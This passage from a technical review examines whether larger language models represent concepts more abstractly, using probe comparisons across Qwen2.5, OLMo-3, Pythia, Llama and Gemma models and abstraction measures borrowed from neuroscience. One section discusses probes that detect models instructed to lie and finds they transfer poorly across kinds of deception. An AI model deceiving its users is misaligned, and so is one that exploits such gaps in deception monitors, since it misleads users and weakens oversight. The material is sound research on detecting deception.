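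Drawing the curve with both PCA and random projection is also useful. PCA favors the model that represents the concept along high-variance directions, and random projection favors the narrower model when the noise is spread evenly. A larger model that leads under both methods very likely has an advantage that equal-sized probes can use.

### Two Qwen2.5 models with the same width

The 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models both have a width of 5,120, so a last-token probe has the same number of input dimensions for each without projection. The 32B model has 2.22 times as many parameters as the 14B model and 64 layers instead of 48. The next step, from 32B to 72B, increases the parameter count by the same factor but also increases the width by 60%.

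The last-token probe's results support the width explanation, because the number of labels needed tracked width rather than parameter count. The half-way label count was 65 for the 14B model and 63 for the 32B model, which have the same width. If it had fallen with the square root of the parameter count, as in Wu and Wei's label law, it would have dropped to about 44 for the 32B model. The estimate fell to 15 for the wider 72B model.

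Judging by the slopes that Wu and Wei report for neighboring sizes, the last-token probe's error fell by between a tenth and three tenths from the 14B to the 32B model. The probe reads the same number of dimensions in both models, so something else must explain the drop.

Wu and Wei also list how many labels their all-layer probe needed to reach a given error on each task. The table shows two of these error targets.

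| Task | 14B, error 0.15 | 32B, error 0.15 | 72B, error 0.15 | 14B, error 0.10 | 32B, error 0.10 | 72B, error 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of statements | 3,700 | 6,800 | 790 | 17,000 | 9,900 | 2,900 |
| Agreement with false claims | 1,000 | 740 | 440 | 2,100 | 1,100 | 780 |
| Policy violations | 8,300 | 5,400 | 2,800 | 150,000 | 110,000 | 88,000 |
| Harmful requests | 170 | 120 | 36 | 460 | 350 | 120 |
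| Harmful requests in jailbreaks | 12,000 | 4,200 | 1,400 | 96,000 | 29,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful requests in agent data | 680 | 460 | 79 | 5,300 | 2,400 | 1,300 |

To reach an error of 0.15, the 32B model needed 0.73 times as many labels as the equally wide 14B model, and the wider 72B model needed 0.29 times as many as the 32B model (geometric means over the six tasks). For an error of 0.10, both ratios were 0.53. Greater width seems to have helped the probe learn quickly from few labels, but the number of labels needed for the lower error fell by the same proportion without it.

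The table is not a strict equal-dimension comparison, because the all-layer probe reads more layers on the 32B model than on the 14B model, and so a third more dimensions. Results are also erratic from one model size to the next; the 7B model, for example, needed more labels than the 3B model. Width probably affects how many labels a probe needs, but the 14B and 32B results suggest that it does not account for the whole fall in error.

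### Training at a fixed width

A model's width stays the same across its training checkpoints. Wu and Wei probed checkpoints of two sizes of OLMo-3, whose developers publish them from the two main stages of training. The table shows the last-token probe's error in classifying statements as true or false with a million labels.

| Checkpoint | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest probed (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
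| End of stage 1 | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of stage 2 | 0.105 | not probed |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| After training as an assistant | 0.096 | 0.062 |

Training cut the 7B model's error by 61% from the earliest checkpoint to the released base model. In this family, each doubling of model size multiplies the last-token probe's error by 0.82, so the same reduction would take almost five doublings. The earliest 32B checkpoint, though wider, also had a higher error than the 7B model at the end of stage 1, which had trained for longer.

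Assistant training also produced its gain without adding width. The checkpoint after the first part of that training, in which the model imitates example answers, was already within 0.002 of the final one. The gain was larger with only 1,000 labels, from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16 for the 7B model.

At every stage in the table, though, the 32B model's error was between 62% and 68% of the 7B model's. This steady advantage could come from the extra dimensions or from the larger model learning more at each stage. Training can also change how many dimensions a model uses. Cheng and colleagues saw intrinsic dimension grow during training, so the geometry of the hidden states can change even when their width is fixed.

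The two OLMo-3 models provide a rough test of width against parameter count, because the 32B model has 4.4 times as many parameters as the 7B model but is only 25% wider (5,120 against 4,096). In the Qwen2.5 family, the last-token probe's error falls with parameter count at a rate that would make the 32B OLMo-3 model's error 34% lower than the 7B model's. The same trend expressed in terms of width predicts a drop of only 13%. The measured drop is 35%, which fits parameter count much better than width, although one pair of models can match a prediction by chance and the rate varies a lot between families.

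### Pairs that no model could have memorized

The OLMo-3 results could reflect stored facts as easily as better concepts. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* uses a task in which stored facts don't help. Each text lists six randomly drawn pairs of a name and a task, adds some distracting words, and then asks for the task paired with one of the names. The pairs are new in every text, so the model can only learn them from the text, and the name in the question does not predict the answer on its own. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question and picks one of 25 possible tasks. Guessing among the six tasks in the text would give 16.7% accuracy.

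The study probed a fixed middle layer in each of five Pythia model sizes at several training checkpoints. The correlation column shows how closely the ranking of checkpoints by accuracy matches their order in training, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Pythia model | Width | Checkpoints | Correlation of accuracy with training | Final probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 768 | 9 | −0.24 | near or below 0.167 |
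| 410M | 1,024 | 10 | 0.47 | near or below 0.167 |
| 1B | 2,048 | 14 | 0.89 | 0.65–0.71 |
| 1.4B | 2,048 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| 6.9B | 4,096 | 7 | 0.96 | 0.65–0.71 |

Probe accuracy jumps between the 410M and 1B models, where width doubles, and stays about the same between the 1.4B and 6.9B models, where it doubles again. If width had a smooth effect, accuracy would have risen in both steps. The 2.8B model might have shown how accuracy changes between the 1.4B and 6.9B models, but the researchers excluded it because its published checkpoints contain duplicate weights.

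The 1.4B model's checkpoints show that a width of 2,048 was not enough on its own. In the study's separate test on texts that the model itself answered wrongly, the probe found the right task in 23% of cases after 1,000 training steps, 23% after 8,000, 51% after 32,000 and 83% after 143,000. These percentages are not exactly comparable, because the layer was chosen separately for each checkpoint and the set of wrong answers changed as the model improved, but the increase is far too large for these differences to explain. Width may still be necessary for the task. The 410M model trained on the same text for as long and never reached comparable accuracy. Its narrower hidden state is one of several possible reasons, since it also has fewer parameters.

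Probe accuracy does not rise with model size in every family. In OLMo-2, it ended at 2.33 times the guessing rate for the 1B model and 1.58 times for the 13B model. The published code omits the program that produced these figures, so readers can't check how the layers were chosen, and the study presents the figures as descriptive.

Layers of one model also have the same width, yet their scores can differ as much as those of different models. In the 1.4B model, a probe on the last layer scored about 0.38, or 2.3 times the guessing rate, while a probe on the best layer scored about 0.70. Wu and Wei found near-chance error, between 0.40 and 0.48, at the first layer of every Qwen2.5 model, including the 72B model, which has 8,192 dimensions. Early layers contain little information about the statement at the token the probe reads, and extra width cannot make up for that.

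*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* also shows that the choice of directions can change the outcome at the same $k$. It reduced the middle layer to $k$ dimensions in two ways. One kept the directions that separate the average hidden states of the different answers. The other kept the directions in which a small change would most affect the model's preference for the correct answer. Over training, the probe on the second set fell behind the probe on the first in the four models up to 1.4B. In the 6.9B model, the estimated trend was in the opposite direction but was not significant. Both methods use the correct answers to choose directions from the layer's full width. A comparison of model sizes that used either method would have to fit the directions on training data only, and the wider model would still have more directions to choose from.

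## Testing whether the larger model's representation is more abstract

Even after control tasks, untrained baselines and equal-dimension comparisons, a larger model can have higher probe accuracy just because it has stored more facts or represents a surface cue more sharply. Abstraction therefore needs its own test, and neuroscientists have developed measures of it because they face the same problem with brain recordings.

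### Three measures from neuroscience

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains abstraction with the example of an animal that sees triangles and circles, some red and some blue. A researcher trains a linear classifier to tell triangles from circles using only the neural responses to red shapes, then tests it on the responses to blue ones. If the classifier also works on the blue shapes, the neurons represent shape in the same way for both colors.

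Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, call the classifier's score on the unseen conditions its cross-condition generalization performance. Unlike ordinary held-out accuracy, this score is measured on whole conditions left out of training, and they average it over every choice of which conditions to leave out.

The parallelism score needs no classifier. For a yes-or-no concept, the researcher pairs each "yes" condition with a "no" condition and subtracts the average response to one from the average response to the other. Each pair gives a coding direction, and the score is the average cosine of the angle between coding directions. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are parallel, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposite. With eight conditions there are four pairs, and so six angles:

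$$\text{parallelism score} = \max_{\text{pairings}}\ \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j).$$

The maximum is there because the researcher may not know which conditions belong together, so the formula tries all 24 possible pairings.

Shattering dimensionality measures how many groupings of the conditions a linear classifier can decode. Eight conditions can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and the measure is the classifier's average held-out accuracy over all 35. It resembles Cover's count of separable labelings, except that it groups conditions instead of single examples.

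High shattering dimensionality makes any one success less informative, since the classifier would have succeeded on most other groupings too. The truth of plain and negated statements about cities shows how the three measures come apart. Let $t$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $g$ be $+1$ for a plain statement and $-1$ for one with "not". The product $tg$ is then $+1$ whenever the city and the country belong together, as in "Toronto is in Canada" and "Toronto is not in Canada". Suppose that a model's hidden states have three dimensions,

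$$h = (a\,t,\ \ g,\ \ c\,t\,g),$$

plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. The number $a$ is the strength with which the model represents truth, and $c$ is the strength with which it represents the match between city and country.

A difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements has weights proportional to $(a, 0, c)$, because truth and match are identical in plain statements. Its average score on negated statements is $(a^2 - c^2)\,t$. The probe therefore transfers if truth is stronger than match, performs at chance if they are equally strong, and gives reversed answers if match is stronger. The cosine between the coding directions for plain and negated statements is $(a^2-c^2)/(a^2+c^2)$.

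| Truth, $a$ | Match, $c$ | Balanced splits a flat surface can separate | Accuracy on truth, trained on all four conditions | Trained on plain, tested on negated | Parallelism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 99% | 0% | −0.6 |

In the third row, truth is perfectly decodable, but a probe trained on plain statements does no better than chance on negated ones. In the second row, the hidden states fill all three dimensions, every split of the conditions is separable, and the probe still transfers. High dimensionality therefore doesn't rule out abstraction.

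A probe trained on both plain and negated statements would find the truth coordinate in every row. This is weak evidence that the direction represents truth, because almost any four points in three dimensions have some direction that separates one pair from the other. The experimenter also has to test the direction on further conditions, such as statements about a different topic.

### What the brain recordings found

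Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys to respond to each of four images by holding or releasing a button. Correct responses to two of the images earned a liquid reward. The correct responses switched between two sets of rules, called contexts, without warning every 50 to 70 trials, so the monkeys had to keep track of the current context. The four images in two contexts made eight conditions. Electrodes recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex.

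In the second or so after an image appeared, a linear classifier decoded context from one of the prefrontal areas with an accuracy of about 0.9, but its cross-condition generalization (accuracy on conditions left out of training) was at chance, as in the third row of the table above. Just before the image appeared, decoding accuracy in the other prefrontal area was about the same, but cross-condition generalization was about 0.8. Similar probe scores can therefore come from representations that differ greatly in abstraction.

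Abstraction and high dimensionality also occurred together. Shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 in the three areas before the image appeared and about 0.88 afterwards, when nearly all of the 35 groupings were decodable. Yet a few variables, such as the value of the outcome, generalized across conditions. Bernardi and colleagues compared the recordings with simulated neurons that represented only context, value and action, along three perpendicular directions. The simulation matched the generalization scores but had clearly lower shattering dimensionality than the real neurons.

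They also trained a small neural network on images of the digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. A linear classifier on the last hidden layer could read all 35 groupings of the digits almost perfectly, but only the two that the network was trained to report generalized across digits. Cross-condition generalization therefore distinguished the trained groupings from the other 33, while ordinary probe accuracy did not.

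Abstraction was also related to behavior. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalization for context fell by 0.07 to 0.11, depending on the area. Ordinary decoding accuracy did not fall significantly, and Bernardi and colleagues treat this as a contrast between the two measures. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because decoding accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07 and its estimates were about three times as noisy.

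Learning can produce abstraction in a fixed population of neurons. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports that a classifier trained to read context from one set of colored stimuli generalized to a second set by the end of learning. Early in learning, cells selective for context in one set tended not to be selective for it in the other.

### Holding out conditions in a language model

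For language models, the conditions are combinations of the concept with other properties of the text, such as topic, negation, format or language. A comparison across sizes could go as follows:

1. Select facts that the smallest model already judges correctly.
2. Write a true and a false statement for every combination of properties.
3. Leave out all statements with one value of a property, such as everything in Spanish, and train the probe on the rest.
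4. Choose the layer and penalty on a different left-out condition from the one used for the final test.
5. Repeat for every property and every model size, and report ordinary held-out accuracy next to the cross-condition score.

Cross-condition accuracy can rise simply because the probe improved everywhere, so both scores are needed. A simple summary is the share of above-chance accuracy that carries over to new conditions. If chance is 50% and a small model scores 70% on familiar conditions and 60% on new ones, half of its above-chance accuracy carries over. A large model that scores 90% and 70% also carries over half, so its representation is no more abstract, although its accuracy on new conditions is 10 points higher. If it scored 90% and 80%, three quarters would carry over. If a larger model only stored more facts, its above-chance accuracy would rise in proportion on both kinds of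 condition, and the share would stay the same.

The fourth step matters because accuracy on familiar conditions doesn't reliably show which layer to use. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers onward generalized well to the negated statements. Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B: the directions for plain and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned. Comparing two models at different relative depths could therefore make one look more abstract than the other.

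The choice between AUROC and accuracy also affects the result. A probe's direction may transfer to a new condition while its cutoff does not, for example if all the hidden states for Spanish text are shifted along that direction. Accuracy would then drop to near 50% while AUROC stayed high. AUROC better measures whether two conditions share a direction, and accuracy measures whether the probe works on the new condition without recalibration.

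Chance levels for the parallelism score depend on the model's width. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.033 at width 896 and 0.011 at width 8,192. A score of 0.05 would be unremarkable in the smallest Qwen2.5 model but significant in the largest, so each model needs its own random baseline. Bernardi and colleagues built theirs by shuffling the condition labels across trials, separately for each neuron, and recomputing the score many times.

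### Truth directions from Llama-2 to Llama-3.1

In an early test of this kind, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others that differed in topic and structure, using the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2. Probes generalized better on the larger models. On the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were more than 95% accurate on Spanish vocabulary with each of three training methods. Probes trained to detect probable text instead of true text did worse than chance on some datasets, so text probability alone doesn't explain the transfer.

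Marks and Tegmark explain the opposite directions in the 13B model with two features, one that matches truth in every dataset and another that matches it in one dataset but is reversed in the other. If the second feature varies more strongly, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two datasets, as in the last row of the table with $a$ and $c$. They suggest that larger models represent the general feature more strongly. Their probes also transferred better when trained on statements together with their opposites. Their explanation predicts this, because the reversed feature no longer helps the probe.

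The evidence comes from only three sizes of one model family, whose widths (4,096, 5,120 and 8,192) rise with size. Marks and Tegmark also note that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from features like "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, repeated the negation test on newer models. They argued that the models were responsible for probes' failures to generalize across negation, which earlier work had blamed on the probes themselves. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts.

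| Model | Width | Topics on which probes transferred to negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 4,096 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 5,120 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4,096 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 8,192 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 8,192 | 6 of 6 |

The comparison between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B is the most useful because the two models have the same width and nearly the same number of parameters. Llama-3.1-8B transferred on four topics and Llama-2-7B on none. Llama-3.1-8B also matched the wider Llama-2-13B. Differences in training therefore seem to matter as much as size, and width alone cannot explain the pattern. Bao and colleagues relate it to the models' general capability rather than their size.

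But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, so a score of 0.55 counted as much as a perfect one. If the probes' directions had nothing to do with truth in the negated statements, each topic would still succeed about half the time, and four or more of the six would succeed about a third of the time. The intermediate results are therefore weak evidence. Six successes or six failures are more informative, since each would occur by luck less than 2% of the time if the topics were independent. The failures on Llama-2-7B suggest that its probes systematically ranked false negated statements above true ones. However, Bao and colleagues probed only one layer in each model (12 or 13 in the smaller ones), and a deeper layer of Llama-2-7B might have given a different result.

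On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on new statements about animals, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. This control shows that training produced the truth direction, but not that different topics share it. The main comparison suggests that they do to some extent. Bao and colleagues also found that probes trained on single statements transferred to pairs joined by "and" or "or".

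In contrast, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truthfulness probes trained on one task generally failed on others. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the study describes as near-orthogonal, and transfer succeeded only between probes with similar directions.

The cosines are weaker evidence than the failures to transfer. At a width of 4,096, two random directions would have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would indicate substantial overlap. Two probes with different weights can also read the same information if the model represents it along several directions. The transfer tests read the last layer at the token that ends the model's output, where probes may depend heavily on how each task formats its answers. Failures there count against a universal truth direction, but they are compatible with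 a shared one for simple statements in the middle layers. The study bears on whether a universal direction exists, not on whether larger models come closer to having one.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* gives a possible reason why a shared direction appears only after enough training. It trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so knowing whether a text had been truthful so far helped the model predict what came next. The network memorized individual facts within a few steps but took much longer to separate true from false statements linearly. If language models learn in the same order, a small or briefly trained model could store many facts without a general representation of truth. The toy model shows that this can happen, but not how often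 it does in real training.

### Deception probes in Gemma 3

Truth directions seem to become more consistent as models become more capable, at least across negation, but deception directions do not show this pattern. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained linear probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 to 27 billion parameters and widths of 1,152 to 5,376 dimensions. In the main dataset, the models answered factual questions under a system prompt that asked for either honest or false answers. The probes had to distinguish honest from false answers using the last token of each answer.

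With all dimensions available, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size, which leaves no room for larger models to do better. Kumar also limited the probe to the leading principal components:

| Components | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
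| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

A probe on one component loses 20% to 40% of the AUROC, while five or more components recover at least 0.90 at every size. Kumar concludes that no single direction represents deception. The table does not quite show that, because the one component is the direction with the most variance, which PCA picks without using the labels. The full linear probe also scores each answer along a single direction, given by its weights, and it was almost perfect. The result does show that deception is not the main source of variation in any of the models. No row has a steady trend with size, so larger models do not seem to concentrate the information in fewer leading components.

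Kumar also looked for a distinct deception subspace by comparing the principal components of honest–deceptive differences with those of the same differences after randomly flipping their signs. No component stood out at any model size. The test probably could not have found one, because flipping a vector's sign does not change how far it extends along any direction, so the flipped data have nearly the same principal components as the real data.

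The transfer results are more relevant to abstraction. Kumar added two datasets, one in which the model deceived while playing a character and one in which its answer contradicted its own estimated belief, then trained probes on each of the three datasets and tested them on the other two. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own dataset, but the average AUROC over the six transfer combinations was between 0.53 and 0.58 for the three smaller models and 0.42 for the 27B model. The probe trained on the role-play dataset transferred best. Its AUROC on the other two datasets was 0.87 and 0.85 for the 4B model, but 0.77 and 0.22 for the 27B model.

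Retraining the probes at the layer that was best for the target dataset did not improve transfer on average at 12B or 27B. Kumar reports a remaining gap between the transferred probes and each dataset's own probe of 0.336 at 12B and 0.425 at 27B, and concludes that types of deception occupy increasingly separate regions as models grow. The average transfer scores used to calculate these gaps are higher than those calculated from the published table, and Kumar doesn't explain the difference. In both cases, the average is lower for the 27B model than for the 12B model.

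The low transfer could reflect the datasets as much as the models. In the main dataset, between 29% and 41% of the answers labeled deceptive were actually correct, because the model had failed to lie. The probe scored these as confidently as the real lies, so it seems to detect the instruction to deceive. Each dataset gives this instruction differently, and a larger model may distinguish these versions more finely. Still, the study shows clearly why accuracy on familiar conditions is weak evidence of abstraction, since the probes were near-perfect on those conditions at every model size but close to chance on other kinds of deception.

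### Does the architecture force linear readability?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* for something close to the claim that a transformer's design guarantees every concept its own direction. If that claim were true, we would not need model size to explain why concepts can be read linearly. Parts of a transformer pass information on through linear maps that are the same in every context. Attention multiplies the hidden states it reads by matrices, and the final layer multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token.

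Their theorem covers features that they call communicable. Such a feature takes the same value in at least two different contexts, and a single set of linear weights $w$ can recover it from the hidden state $h$ in all of them. The recovered value is $w \cdot h$, so components of $h$ orthogonal to $w$ don't affect it. The relevant information therefore lies in the same subspace in every context.

This argument is sound, but it assumes that one set of weights can read the feature in every context, which is part of what the abstraction test is meant to establish. Even if this holds, a probe may not generalize across conditions. In the third row of the table with $a$ and $c$, one set of weights reads truth in both plain and negated statements, yet a probe trained only on plain statements is at chance on negated ones. The theorem also doesn't predict which concepts are communicable, or that more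 of them are communicable in larger models.

A model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions, so the tokens' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Saurez and colleagues argue that this pushes the model to build them from shared features, such as "is a country". By that reasoning, the pressure should be greatest in models with the fewest dimensions. If it were the main cause of abstraction, smaller models would have more abstract representations, but Marks and Tegmark reported the opposite.

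To test the role of linear maps, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96, and replaced its linear output layer with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on its hidden states reached only about 20%. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. A transformer can therefore solve a task without making the answer linearly readable when its output layer doesn't require it.

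They also tested whether the word for a concept gives the direction for that concept in other contexts. In 91.5% of Llama-3-8B's attention heads, the direction of a country's name matched a description of that country, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", better than descriptions of other countries. Matching a name to a description that doesn't contain it is a form of cross-condition generalization. The four models in the study, which include GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, come from several families, so the results do not show how the effect changes with size.

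### Adding and removing a direction

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Causal tests check for this by changing the hidden state along the probe's direction while the model runs and measuring how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark prompted LLaMA-2 to label Spanish–English translations as true or false. While the model processed a false statement, they added the probe's truth direction to its hidden states, scaled so that the probe's output for an average false statement would match its output for an average true one. They subtracted it for true statements.

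The paper's measure compares the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" before and after the intervention. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.8 on true statements and −0.6 on false ones, and adding the direction raises the average on false statements to 0.1. That increase of 0.7 is half of the 1.4 gap between true and false statements, so the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treats false statements just as it treats true ones.

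| Source of the direction | Type of probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Statements about cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction found in statements about cities changed the model's judgment of translations. This is stronger evidence of a shared representation than transfer of probe accuracy, because the direction affects the model's behavior. With logistic regression, the effect was several times larger in the 70B model, but with difference of means it did not grow with model size. The logistic-regression result may therefore show only that this method found a better direction in the larger model.

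The direction in the last row of the table came from text that is neither true nor false, yet it was almost as effective at making the model treat false statements as true. A causal effect alone therefore doesn't show that a direction represents truth. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in these translations, so the experiment can't separate them. Running it on negated statements, where the two are opposed, would be a better test.

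Removing one direction from the hidden states does not show whether the model needs the information encoded there, because other directions may encode the same information. Jiang gives a two-dimensional example. Suppose a model writes the same yes-or-no value $y$ into both coordinates, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first. Deleting the first coordinate leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new probe trained on the changed hidden states reads $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. The model's performance collapses if later layers read the first coordinate and does not change if they read the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs $y$, because the deletion did not remove it from the hidden states.

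Jiang found the same thing in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a sequence of bits has contained an odd number of ones. When Jiang deleted a probe's direction and fitted a new probe, the new one recovered the original accuracy almost everywhere, for example scoring 0.988 where the first had scored 0.987. A better procedure repeatedly fits a probe and deletes its direction until no linear probe beats chance. Deleting many directions can harm a network whatever they represent, so Jiang compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions.

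Deleting single directions had removed at most 4.9% of the networks' accuracy on two tasks, tracking bits and combining permutations. Deleting the whole subspace removed between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed no more than 4%. In one training run, deleting 23 directions left a new probe at chance, but the network still solved the task. The linearly readable information in that layer was therefore unnecessary, though a nonlinear version may have survived.

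Removing a concept requires deleting more directions in wider models, which complicates comparisons between model sizes. Jiang's small networks were 128 dimensions wide, and deleting up to 100 directions reduced a probe to chance accuracy in only some of them. In pretrained models with a width of 768, deleting 256 directions reduced the probe to chance in 4 of 16 cases. Wider hidden states can represent the same value along more directions, so deleting one of them should do less damage to a larger model even if it relies on the concept just as much. For each model size, experiments should therefore report how accurately a refitted probe can still predict the concept after the deletion, and how much damage is done by deleting random subspaces of the same dimension.

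## Checking published claims that larger models represent concepts better

Five papers compare probe scores across model sizes and report that larger language models better represent places and dates, whether an answer is correct, how hard a problem is, and whether a prompt comes from a test. None of the papers includes a control task or an untrained baseline in its main comparison. Some do hold out whole groups of examples or match the number of dimensions, and those results show how much of each claim is still supported.

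### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (*Language Models Represent Space and Time*, 2023) ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and creative works through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and widths of 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192. They used ridge regression to predict coordinates or a date from the hidden state of each name or headline's last token, with a penalty tuned on the training data. The share of variation explained, $R^2$, rose with each increase in model size on all six datasets.

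They also left out blocks of data, such as every place in one country or every figure from one century, and tested the probe on the missing block. They scored it by proximity error, the share of other items whose predictions land closer to an item's true location than the item's own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the 7B model, places around the world had an error of 0.071 when the training data included other places from the same country and 0.170 when it did not. The probe beat chance by 0.429 on countries in its training data and by 0.330 on new ones, so it kept 77% of its above-chance performance. The table repeats this calculation for the other datasets.

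| Dataset | $R^2$, 7B | $R^2$, 70B | Error on new blocks, 7B | Error on new blocks, 70B | Carried over, 7B | Carried over, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.170 | 0.164 | 77% | 78% |
| Places in the US | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 87% | 82% |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.473 | 0.433 | 16% | 28% |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.133 | 0.119 | 99% | 99% |
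| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.158 | 0.122 | 97% | 96% |
| News headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.264 | 0.200 | 98% | 94% |

Only the New York probe generalized clearly more in the larger model, and its error on new boroughs was still close to chance. On the other datasets, the 70B model placed familiar items better, but no larger share of that ability generalized, as we would expect if the model had simply stored more facts. The test is weak for dates, though, because a probe trained on the decades on either side of a missing one only has to interpolate.

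Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole countries when training their probes because a probe can predict locations accurately even if the model doesn't represent space. If a model has a separate direction for each country, the probe can map each direction to that country's coordinates and place every city at the center of its country. For held-out countries, their probes usually got the position relative to other places right but not the absolute position. The paper calls this weak evidence that the model represents space and that the probe memorizes how to convert the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude.

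Leaving out whole types of item, such as all natural landmarks, gave results more favorable to abstraction. Between the 7B and 70B models, the share of above-chance performance that carried over rose from 81% to 91% for US places and from 70% to 79% for headlines. It fell from 71% to 67% for creative works and hardly changed for places worldwide.

Two further results are relevant to width. Gurnee and Tegmark replaced the linear probe with a network of 256 nonlinear units, which can compute some of the functions that a wider model's extra dimensions might supply. On places in the world, this raised the 7B model's $R^2$ from 0.881 to 0.897, closing about half the gap to the linear probe's score on the 70B model. On US places it closed about a third of the gap, and on the other four datasets it did worse than the linear probe. They also trained probes on the $k$ leading principal components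 of each model and plotted $R^2$ against $k$. They wanted to know whether thousands of weights had let the probes memorize, so they discuss the effect of $k$ rather than model size.

Gurnee and Tegmark also probed six Pythia models, and the Llama-2 models did much better. Llama-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B have the same width and almost the same number of parameters, so neither quantity can explain a gap between those two models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the cause is the training data, which was 2 trillion tokens for Llama-2 and 300 billion for Pythia.

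### A width check that adds no dimensions

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, extended the geography experiment to much smaller models and to other families, including GPT-2, OPT and BERT. They prompted each model with "Where is X in the world?" for 39,504 places and probed the last token of the place name. $R^2$ rose with model size in nearly every family, and even probes on tiny models produced recognizable maps.

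One study is unusual in testing the effect of width directly. It joined each hidden state to a copy of itself, which doubles the number of dimensions without adding information, and the probes did slightly worse on every model. From this, the study concludes that dimensionality alone did not cause the larger models' advantage.

The check could hardly have come out any other way. A probe that reads the same hidden state $h$ twice, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, predicts $(w_1 + w_2)\cdot h$, which a single set of weights $w = w_1 + w_2$ could do as well. Ridge regression charges $\lambda(\lVert w_1\rVert^2 + \lVert w_2\rVert^2)$ for the two sets, and for a given sum this is smallest when they are equal:

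$$w_1 = w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}w \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda\left(\lVert w_1\rVert^2 + \lVert w_2\rVert^2\right) = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

Doubling the hidden state by copying it is equivalent to halving the probe's regularization penalty on the original, so the small drop in accuracy shows that a weaker penalty hurt slightly. Copying doesn't add new functions of the input, as a wider model's extra dimensions do, so it can't test whether extra dimensions alone raise probe accuracy. Widening the small models with random nonlinear features would have tested this.

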